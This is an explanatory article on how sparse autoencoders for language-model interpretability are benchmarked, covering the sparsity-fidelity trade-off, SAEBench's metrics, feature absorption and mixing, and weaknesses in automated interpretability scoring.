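# Sparse autoencoder benchmarks and whether better reconstruction gives more understandable features

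## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is it usually judged?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into features a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network by working out which algorithms it has learned. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs since 2023, and they support most of them by showing that the new SAE reconstructs the larger network's activity more accurately than earlier ones. But people want SAEs for the understandable features, and it isn't obvious that accurate reconstruction produces them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a benchmark of eight metrics, most of which evaluate the features rather than the reconstruction.

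### Encoder, decoder and loss

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds a vector for every token, called an activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long and which later layers use in their computations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to fire for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, and the starting point of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), is superposition. Under superposition, a model represents each concept as a direction in the vector space, and it represents many more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. This works because only a few concepts are present on any one input, which keeps interference low.

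An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and produces a much longer vector $f(x)$, nearly all zeros. The decoder turns $f(x)$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the $W$s and $b$s, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation value of one unit, called a latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a few of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation value.

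Many papers call latents "features". It helps to reserve *feature* for a property that the model under study represents, because we still have to check whether a given latent captures one.

Training pushes down a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the sum of the latents' activation values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents, but they use the sum because that number changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. The formula doesn't reward latents that a person can name. The approach relies on the hope that a sparse and accurate description will also be one that people can name.

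The L1 penalty makes latent values too small, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if an SAE has a single latent whose correct value is 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$. This is smallest at $f = 0.5$, so the SAE outputs half the correct value even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction. Most of the newer designs began as ways to avoid shrinkage.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

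L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE, and most published work uses values between about 20 and 200.

One measure of fidelity is mean squared error (MSE), the squared distance from the loss above averaged over many tokens. MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the error of a trivial method that always outputs the mean activation. One minus that ratio is the variance explained, which is 0 for the trivial method and 1 for a perfect copy.

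Both of these compare vectors, and an SAE could get most of a vector right while missing the part that later layers depend on. Loss recovered is a check on that. The researcher puts the reconstruction in place of the original activation, lets the model run on, and records how well it predicts the next token. The score places the result on a scale between two reference runs:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

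Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's next-token loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it ("zero-ablation").

Suppose the original loss is 2.5, zero-ablation raises it to 12, and the SAE raises it to 2.7. The score is $(12 - 2.7)/(12 - 2.5) = 9.3/9.5$, or about 0.98. Yet an increase of 0.2 is large for a language model. If loss is measured in nats, the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 18% on (geometric) average. The score is still high because the formula divides the increase by 9.5, which is large only because zero-ablation wrecks the model. An SAE that increased the loss by twice as much, to 2.9, would still score 0.96. If zero-ablation had raised the loss only to 4.5, the first SAE would have scored 0.90.

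Gao and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this with an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that compute is the more natural scale. Their measure has not replaced loss recovered. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) still reports variance explained and loss recovered from zero-ablation, along with one of SAEBench's probing tests.

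### The frontier, and the designs that compete on it

Neither L0 nor fidelity is much use alone, because a design can raise its fidelity by using more active latents. Principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its main axes of variation, is the extreme case. Karvonen and colleagues include it as a baseline, and it reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about as large as the number of dimensions in the activation. So researchers train several SAEs of each design at different L0s, plot fidelity against L0, and compare the curves. The best fidelity reached at each L0 is the sparsity-fidelity frontier. When researchers claim that a new design is better, they usually mean that its curve lies above the old one's, so it needs fewer active latents for the same fidelity. For instance, in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many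 as ReLU SAEs.

Seven designs recur in the literature and make up SAEBench's own collection:

- ReLU, the original, is the encoder and loss given above.
- Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their strength, and put the sparsity penalty on the selection only.
- TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest latents on each token and zero the rest, so they need no penalty and the researcher sets L0 directly.
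- BatchTopK SAEs spread the same budget over a whole batch of tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw some tokens use a single latent and others more than 80.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold, below which it counts as off, and penalise L0 itself by way of an estimated slope.
- P-annealing changes the loss function and not the network.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest several SAEs inside one another, as *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes: a small group of latents has to reconstruct the input unaided, then a larger group containing it, and so on up to the full width.

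*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case to show why a threshold helps. In this case, a latent's raw value is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low positive values through, so the latent fires when it shouldn't and L0 goes up. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false firings, but it also lowers the true values, which reduces fidelity. A threshold removes the false firings without changing the true values.

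These are improvements in bookkeeping, and real ones. Whether they make any latent easier to name is something the curve cannot show.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can test an image classifier on pictures that people have labelled, but they have no list of a language model's true features to test an SAE against. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, traces the measurement problem to this. Researchers cannot count how many of the true features an SAE has found, so they use proxies. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add that researchers cannot fully observe either the concepts in the model or how those concepts relate to the latents. A latent that looks sensible may therefore be a genuine feature or, according to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a geometric artefact of reconstruction.

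In special settings, researchers can check an SAE against known answers. If the model was trained on a board game, they can compare latents with the state of the board. They can also generate artificial activations from directions they chose, then look for those directions in the SAE. How far these results apply to a language model trained on ordinary text is a matter of judgement.

SAEs are usually judged by the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, for fairly practical reasons. Measuring it requires no labels, only text and the model. It is close to what training optimises, so it responds to changes in design. It is also steady. Chanin tracked a range of metrics during SAE training, and none separated one SAE from another as clearly and stably as MSE did. Human judgement is slower and has tended to be inconclusive. When expert raters compared Gated and ReLU latents in a small double-blind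 study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not establish that either kind was easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledged that they tested BatchTopK only on fidelity and sparsity. They guessed, reasonably, that its latents would be about as interpretable as TopK's because the two architectures are similar.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. They released a first version of SAEBench in December 2024 and a much revised one in March 2025, and in 2026 Chanin called it the de facto standard. It is meant to let researchers compare new designs, tune their settings and choose an SAE for a particular job, based on properties that users care about. Its eight metrics fall under four headings.

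| Heading | Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE in place |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model predicts where a latent fires from a written description of it |
| Concept detection | *k*-sparse probing | How well the *k* most relevant latents classify a known concept |
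| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How far a more specific latent has taken over a general latent's work |
| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers and leave its language French |
| Feature disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents strips an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
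| Feature disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one class's latents harms only that class's classifier |
| Feature disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares the rest |

The accompanying software, *SAE Bench*, has since gained a second version of sparse probing with many more datasets.

A benchmark for SAEs also needs SAEs that differ in one respect at a time, but published ones differ in many at once, so Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 of their own. These cover the seven designs at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0s, doubling from 20 to 640. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Half were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, and half on layer 8 of Pythia-160M,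 a research model less than a tenth of that size. The main comparisons use Gemma. Several metrics depend on the model having solid knowledge of things like spelling and professions. Pythia's knowledge of these is probably weaker, so a poor score there could be due to the model rather than the SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into one score. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and users differ in what they need, so any set of weights would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs. Zhang and Wang object that the field keeps adding metrics without having said what they are jointly for. They propose a target from which metrics should be derived: a set of latents that correspond one-to-one with concepts, leave no concept out, include no dead units, and fire only a few at a time. The target is clear, but there is still no ground truth to check the latents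 against, and their scheme uses reconstruction fidelity as a proxy for completeness. For now, users have to choose metrics based on the kind of interpretability they want.

### Four things called "interpretable"

Researchers mean at least four things when they call a latent understandable. It is legible if a person can correctly say what it responds to or does. It may match a concept people already had, such as French text or the profession of nurse. It is disentangled if someone can change it without affecting other concepts, and useful if it helps someone do a task better than they could without it. Automated interpretability scores are meant to measure legibility, probing and absorption test the match with known concepts, and RAVEL, SCR and TPP test disentanglement. The closest test of usefulness is unlearning, which resembles a task someone might want done.

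A latent that fires only on biographies of female nurses would be easy to understand. But it would match neither "nurse" nor "woman" on a list of known concepts, and it would detect either one poorly. Switching it off would affect gender and profession together, so it couldn't be used to change just one of them. An auditor looking for occupational stereotypes might still find it the most useful latent in the SAE.

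Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They make similar distinctions and stress that the definitions give no reason to expect that doing well on one property means doing well on another. They add a stricter requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, under which an explanation must identify computations that the original model uses. Usefulness is the hardest property to pin down because it depends on the task. In one of their examples, a system removes information about which language a text is in from its representation so that search works across languages, while other work strengthens that information to make a model answer in a chosen language.

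## Why would better reconstruction make features easier to understand, and where does the reasoning fail?

The case for judging SAEs by reconstruction rests on four premises:

1. A language model represents its features as directions in activation space.
2. Only a few features are present on any one token.
3. Given that, the sparsest code that still reconstructs the activations accurately will consist of those feature directions.
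4. A person can understand the model's features, so latents that match them will be legible.

Together, these premises imply that a new design with higher fidelity at the same L0 should have latents that are easier to understand. Some of the premises have much better support than others, and there are at least three known ways to improve the sparsity-fidelity trade-off while making the latents worse.

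### What supports each premise

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. On the token "Canada", for example, the activation would be roughly the sum of a "country" direction, a "North America" direction, a "starts with C" direction and a few more. There is decent evidence for this. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) cites Neel Nanda's finding that, in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear methods could both read the state of the board from the activations and edit it. But Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle, which a single direction can't capture.

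Sparsity is plausible, since most concepts are irrelevant to most text, but it is harder to check without a list of the true features. Sparse features also may not make up the whole activation. When Gao and colleagues modelled how reconstruction error falls as SAEs get wider, their curves fitted much better if they included a minimum error that remains however many latents are added. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, perhaps including plain noise. The minimum was lower at higher L0, so some of it may only reflect the limit on active latents. Reconstructing noise more accurately would increase an SAE's fidelity without improving its features.

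The step from sparse codes to the right directions has some mathematics behind it, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, review. A theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad covers the case where the directions are already known. If an activation combines $k$ of them, no other code is as sparse provided that

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity (ignoring sign) between any two directions. With $\mu = 0.1$, the guarantee covers at most five active features, well short of the 20 to 200 latents that SAEs typically use. Recovery can still succeed beyond that point, and a later result on learning the directions themselves is more generous. It allows a number of active features that grows with $1/\mu^2$, which is 100 for the same $\mu$, up to a constant.

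Small experiments also support this step. Chanin and colleagues generated artificial activations from four orthogonal features that fired independently, and an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. But the theorems and this experiment are about the best possible code. A benchmark compares SAEs that all fall short of it, and the theorems don't imply that an SAE with lower error is closer to the right directions.

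The assumption that a model's features are legible to people has the least support. No theorem connects those features to human concepts, and a model could well rely on features that people have no words for. The evidence is that people who look at latents often recognise a pattern. Gao and colleagues call their own observation of this anecdotal.

### One latent for every activation

Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct perfectly and still be uninteresting. A finite SAE could do the same on a fixed set of tokens, such as the 500 million on which Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their SAEs. It would have 500 million latents, each with a decoder direction of length 1 that points exactly along one token's activation. The encoder would use the same directions and keep only the largest value. For any of those tokens, the largest value would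 belong to the latent that points the same way as the activation, and it would equal the activation's length. Multiplying that value by the latent's decoder direction would give back the activation exactly.

This SAE has zero error at an L0 of 1, so no other SAE can beat it on those tokens. But when latent 48,201 fires, we learn only that the token was number 48,201. The SAE has memorised the activations without finding anything they have in common.

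Nobody would train this SAE, and researchers can rule it out by comparing only SAEs of the same width. Gao and colleagues argue that comparing errors across widths is unfair because a wider SAE can reach a low error more easily. But same-width comparisons don't help a researcher decide how wide an SAE should be, and choosing by fidelity alone will usually lead to the widest one. Measures based on description length, which a later section covers, counter this by also counting the bits needed to specify which latent fired.

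A milder form of the problem occurs in real SAEs. As an SAE gets wider, a latent for "math" may split into separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry", which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Splits like this were more common in sparser SAEs.

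Splitting isn't necessarily bad, since both "L" latents are easy to understand. Whether someone would prefer a single latent depends on what they want to do. But when a feature is split, they have to find all the pieces, and the number of pieces can keep growing as the autoencoder gets wider, until each latent covers a single activation.

Extra width may not even improve fidelity. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 models and judged them mainly by the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. On the outputs of attention layers, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption may be responsible, but they didn't test this. The result could also occur if wide SAEs are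 simply harder to train.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is a more serious problem because it affects SAEs of ordinary width and makes latents misleading. It arises when one feature implies another. Suppose "mammal" is present on 10% of tokens and "pig" on 2%, and every pig is a mammal. An SAE could have one latent for each feature. Or it could have a latent for "pig" and a latent for "mammal except pig", with the mammal direction added to the pig latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction is then the same, but fewer latents fire:

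| Token | Share of tokens | Active with separate latents | Active with absorption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pig | 2% | mammal, pig | pig |
| Other mammal | 8% | mammal | mammal except pig |
| Anything else | 90% | none | none |
| Expected L0 | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

So absorption cuts L0 by a sixth without making reconstruction worse, and the SAE whose latents are harder to understand achieves the better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. If the design fixes L0 in advance, as TopK does, absorption instead frees a place for another latent, which lowers reconstruction error.

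Chanin and colleagues proved that training can reach this solution gradually. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On a pig token the mammal latent has the value $1-\delta$, and the pig latent has the value 1 and a decoder direction of "pig" plus $\delta$ times "mammal". The output is

$$(1-\delta)\,\text{mammal} + (\text{pig} + \delta\,\text{mammal}) = \text{pig} + \text{mammal}$$

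which is correct for every $\delta$. Meanwhile the L1 penalty depends on the expected sum of the two latents' values:

$$0.08 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (2-\delta) = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta$$

Every increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves towards full absorption. In the proof, the pig latent's decoder direction can grow longer. Many SAEs fix that length at 1. The sum at full absorption is then about 0.108, still less than 0.12.

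Chanin and colleagues took the four independent features from before and made one of them, the specific feature, fire only when another, the general feature, was present. The SAE, which had recovered all four, now absorbed the general feature into the specific one. This also happened in a BatchTopK SAE, so the effect didn't depend on an L1 penalty. It didn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's latent still fired at only about two-thirds of its normal strength on inputs with both.

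Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a real model. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that looks like a detector for tokens starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches). Yet it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead, and its decoder direction contains a small "starts with S" component. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using letter information that the SAE had put in the "short" latent.

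Someone who looked at examples of the first latent would reasonably label it "starts with S" and would not know that it misses "short". This matters most when people need a latent to catch every case, such as when they use it to detect deception.

### Scoring absorption

Chanin and colleagues counted a case of absorption only when the expected latents did not fire at all and a single other latent clearly dominated. By this count, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where the expected latents fire weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. It also relies on switching latents off at the token being spelled, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because the model has already copied the letter information to a later token.

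Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench's absorption score to avoid these limits. It keeps the first-letter task and works as follows:

1. For each letter, train a linear classifier (a probe) on the model's own activations. Treat the probe's direction $p$ as the true direction of, say, "starts with S".
2. Find the latent that best predicts the letter by itself. This is the first main latent. Add the next-best latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and continue in the same way. This step keeps ordinary splitting, such as "l" and "L", from counting as absorption.
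3. Take the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. For each active latent, multiply its activation value by the component of its decoder direction along $p$. This is how much of "starts with S" the latent contributes.
4. Add up the main latents' contributions to get $M$. If $M$ is at least as large as the component of the original activation along $p$, the token scores 0.
5. Otherwise, add up the positive contributions of the other latents, which count as absorbing latents, to get $A$. The token's score is $A/(A+M)$.
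6. Average over all the tokens from step 3.

Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of 10 along the "starts with S" direction. The main latents contribute 2 and other latents contribute 6, so the token's score is $6/(6+2) = 0.75$. The remaining 2 is reconstruction error, which the ratio excludes. If 5% of tokens score 0.75 and the rest score 0, the average score is 0.0375. SAEBench reports one minus the average, here about 0.96, so that higher is better.

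The new score is more lenient than the old one about what counts as absorption. With SAEBench's published settings, any active latent with a positive component along $p$ qualifies, however small the component. If the main latents contribute 9.5 out of 10 and some unrelated latents add 0.3, the token scores 0.03 even though no absorption has occurred. Small differences between SAEs may therefore mean little. Larger ones are informative, such as the low absorption of Matryoshka SAEs, which a later section compares with their fidelity. The score also measures absorption only in spelling features, so it is indirect evidence of whether the same SAE absorbs "mammal" into "pig".

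### Mixing when L0 is too low

Absorption makes an SAE sparser without changing its reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied a case in which bad latents lower the reconstruction error. This happens when an SAE has to use fewer latents than there are features present.

Researchers generated activations from 50 orthogonal features with random correlations, with an average of 11 features present at once. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs at different L0s. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. The SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, but others were mixtures of features. In the SAE with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features.

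Because they knew the true features, they could also build a correct SAE by hand and restrict it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. Across the L0s they tested, the trained SAE had the lower error whenever L0 was below 11. In that range, a new training method that found the true features would look worse than existing methods on a plot of fidelity against L0.

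A smaller example from the same paper shows why mixing features can reduce reconstruction error. Feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature B on another 40%, and the remaining 20% have neither. Both features have length 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. If the latent for A points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, because the reconstruction leaves out B. The average error over all inputs is 0.4. If the latent instead combines A and B in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error is about 0.31 on A alone and 0.08 on the pair, and the average falls to 0.154.

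This calculation assumes the SAE's other latent stays fixed on B. If that latent can also change, the SAE can reach zero error by absorption, with one latent for A alone and one for A and B together. So the two problems are closely related, and a tight limit on active latents makes both more likely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved a general result for a simplified SAE. If some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE can use, tilting a correct latent slightly towards a missing feature lowers the error, so training will move the SAE away from the correct solution even if it starts there. They observed this in a model with five features, with an average of two present per input, when they started an SAE at the exact solution and set its L0 to 1.8.

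The proof only requires features to occur together for mixing to improve reconstruction, but in the experiments, mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. Features that tended not to occur together mixed with a negative sign. The mismatch is most likely because the proof leaves out the bias terms, which in a real SAE can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Negative mixing would be hard to interpret in a language model. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely appear together.

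Raising L0 later in training may not correct the wrong latents an SAE learns when L0 is too low. In the 50-feature model, an SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end of training, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

It is less clear how much of this happens in language models, where nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at a range of L0s on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and looked for indirect signs of mixing. They measured the average similarity between decoder directions, which should rise when many latents contain a bit of the same feature, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked at around the same point. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100. If they are right, most comparisons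 on the frontier use L0s at which mixing lowers the error.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 200.

The similarity curve for Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. When Chanin and colleagues looked at first-letter latents in Gemma Scope, the cleanest came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best value differed between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single correct L0.

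### What fidelity is still good for

These cases show that high fidelity at a low L0 doesn't guarantee latents that are easy to understand, but fidelity may still matter. Memorising activations requires an enormously wide SAE. Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so it comes from the pressure for sparsity. Mixing features lowers the reconstruction error only when L0 is too low. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE trained to minimise reconstruction error found every feature when L0 was correct.

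Even if an SAE's latents are easy to understand, they can't explain what the model does with the parts of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 made the model much worse at predicting text, so it must have left out a good deal that GPT-4 uses.

There is also some evidence that fidelity and feature quality improve together. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs, which reconstruct better at a given L0, generally had latents that matched known concepts better, were easier to describe with simple text patterns, and had narrower effects on the model's output. Raising L0 also improves reconstruction, and it helped with known concepts and narrow effects, but it made the latents harder to describe with text patterns.

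Much worse reconstruction is therefore a good reason to reject an SAE, but slightly better reconstruction is much weaker evidence in its favour, especially at a low L0, where absorption or mixing could explain the improvement.

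## How does a language model score whether a feature can be explained?

Fidelity is weak evidence that a person could understand a latent, so researchers also try to measure legibility directly. Asking people is slow, and an SAE can have 65,000 latents, so they usually use a language model. The model reads text on which a latent fires and writes a short description, such as "names of French cities". Then a model that has only the description predicts where the latent fires in other text. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score. A latent with a high score is probably legible, because a short description is enough to predict where it fires.

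### From simulation to yes-or-no questions

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then simulated the neuron, which meant predicting its activation on every token. The score was the correlation between the real and simulated activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

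$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

where $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the simulated one, bars denote averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the test sequences.

This score combines two abilities, finding the right sequences and finding the right tokens within them. Some of the test sequences were the ones that activated the neuron most, and OpenAI's files list those first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity on the first five sequences and nowhere else, without using the text or the description. Across 400 neurons, it scored 0.227, and GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so the exact margin means little, but a rule that doesn't use the description shouldn't be competitive.

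Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with tests that need less compute, two of which became standard. In detection, the judge (a language model) sees the description and a piece of text and says whether the latent fires anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, the judge sees text with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description, so it tests whether the description picks out the right tokens, while detection tests whether it picks out the right contexts.

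Detection and fuzzing are both still in use. *DECODE* (2026) applies them to latents from Gemma-2-9B, with random guessing scoring 0.5. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, stores fuzzing results, and SAEBench uses a form of detection. Detection looks like the safer choice because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that detection was the most stable of the scores it compared and that fuzzing was unreliable under every condition it tested.

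Fuzzing also has a shortcut. Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 small use 17-token extracts, and when the latent fires in an extract, its strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token. The marks in those extracts nearly always include the ninth token, and the marks in the other extracts almost never do. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Over 500 latents, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on extracts where the latent fires and the accuracy on extracts where it doesn't.)

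Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from its code. The rule's score dropped to 0.880 when the marks in the non-firing extracts had random positions. The language models probably weren't using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But the test can't show that a judge needed the description to do well. SAEBench avoids this problem by leaving its test sequences unmarked.

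### SAEBench's procedure

Karvonen and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both to write the descriptions and to judge them. For each SAE, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample 1,000 latents, leaving out dead ones.
2. Run the SAE on two million tokens of text. For each latent, collect the sequences with the highest activations, plus some "importance-weighted" sequences, drawn with probability proportional to activation.
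3. Put markers around the tokens on which the latent fires, and ask GPT-4o-mini for a description.
4. Build a test set of 14 sequences: 10 random ones, 2 with top activations and 2 importance-weighted ones. Shuffle them and leave out the markers.
5. Give GPT-4o-mini the description and the 14 sequences, and ask which ones activate the latent. "None" is an allowed answer.
6. Score the latent by the fraction of the 14 judgements that are correct, and average over latents.

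This takes about nine minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card.

The test set contains many more negatives than positives, which affects how we should read the scores. Suppose none of the random sequences activates the latent. A judge that always answers "None" is then right about 10 sequences out of 14 and scores 0.71 without using the description. Some other possibilities are:

| Judge's answers | Correct out of 14 | Score |
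| --- | --- | --- |
| "Fires" on everything | 4 | 0.29 |
| A coin flip for each sequence | 7 on average | 0.50 |
| "None" | 10 | 0.71 |
| "Fires" on the two top sequences only | 12 | 0.86 |
| "Fires" on all four positives and two random sequences | 12 | 0.86 |
| All correct | 14 | 1.00 |

SAEBench's published method does not correct for this. Karvonen and colleagues describe the score in their documentation as the accuracy of the predicted activations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the test on 90 SAEs and, in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the score as the plain fraction of correct answers. With balanced accuracy, the "None" judge would score 0.5.

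For example, Chanin obtained an average of 0.839 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. This means that the judge got an average of 11.7 out of 14 sequences right, 1.7 more than it would by always answering "None". It does not mean that 84% of the latents are interpretable. If we rescale the scores so that 0.71 becomes 0% and 1 becomes 100%, this SAE gets about 44%. Rescaling also makes differences between SAEs larger, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.84 becomes about a seventh of the range.

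The floor falls below 0.71 when some of the random sequences activate the latent. In an SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about once every 50 tokens. With 65,000 latents and the same L0, it fires about once every 800 tokens. Random sequences therefore contain more positives for the narrower SAE, so a judge that always answers "None" scores lower on it. The difference is smaller for a typical latent than these averages suggest, since a few very active latents pull the averages up. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally rise with width and are often better at low L0. Part of that pattern could come from a higher floor rather than more understandable latents.

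### What a high score can miss

A description can be much too broad and still score well. Suppose a latent fires only on reviews of Italian restaurants, and its description is "food". The judge will correctly pick the four positives, and if none of the ten random sequences mentions food, it will get those right too. The score is then 1.0, even though the description is wrong about most food-related text. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that developed detection and fuzzing, acknowledges this problem in a blog post. Its methods favour recall (catching the cases where a latent fires), and random counterexamples only weakly test precision (not predicting firing where there is none). The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific.

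Harder counterexamples would help, and EleutherAI proposes taking them from text that activates neighbouring latents. For the Italian restaurant latent, these might be reviews of French restaurants. EleutherAI also describes a reverse test, in which a language model writes text that fits the description and the score is how often the latent fires on it. This would quickly show that "food" is too broad a description. However, the model might write only the most obvious cases. For a latent that fires on "stop" after a negation, it could produce many sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

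Latents with more than one meaning can also score well. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. Purely random test sequences would probably mention neither, so any description would get a perfect score as long as the judge kept answering "does not fire". SAEBench avoids this extreme by always including positives. But suppose Socrates produces the stronger activations and the description mentions only him. The latent scores 1.0 if all four positives are about Socrates, and 0.86 if both importance-weighted sequences are about Los Angeles and the judge misses them.

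The judge also rarely sees text that activates a latent weakly, because the positives are either the strongest examples or a sample that favours strong ones. A latent might therefore score well because it has a clear meaning at full strength, even if it fires on miscellaneous text at a tenth of that strength. SAEBench's question is also yes-or-no, so a description can score well without explaining what makes the latent fire more or less strongly.

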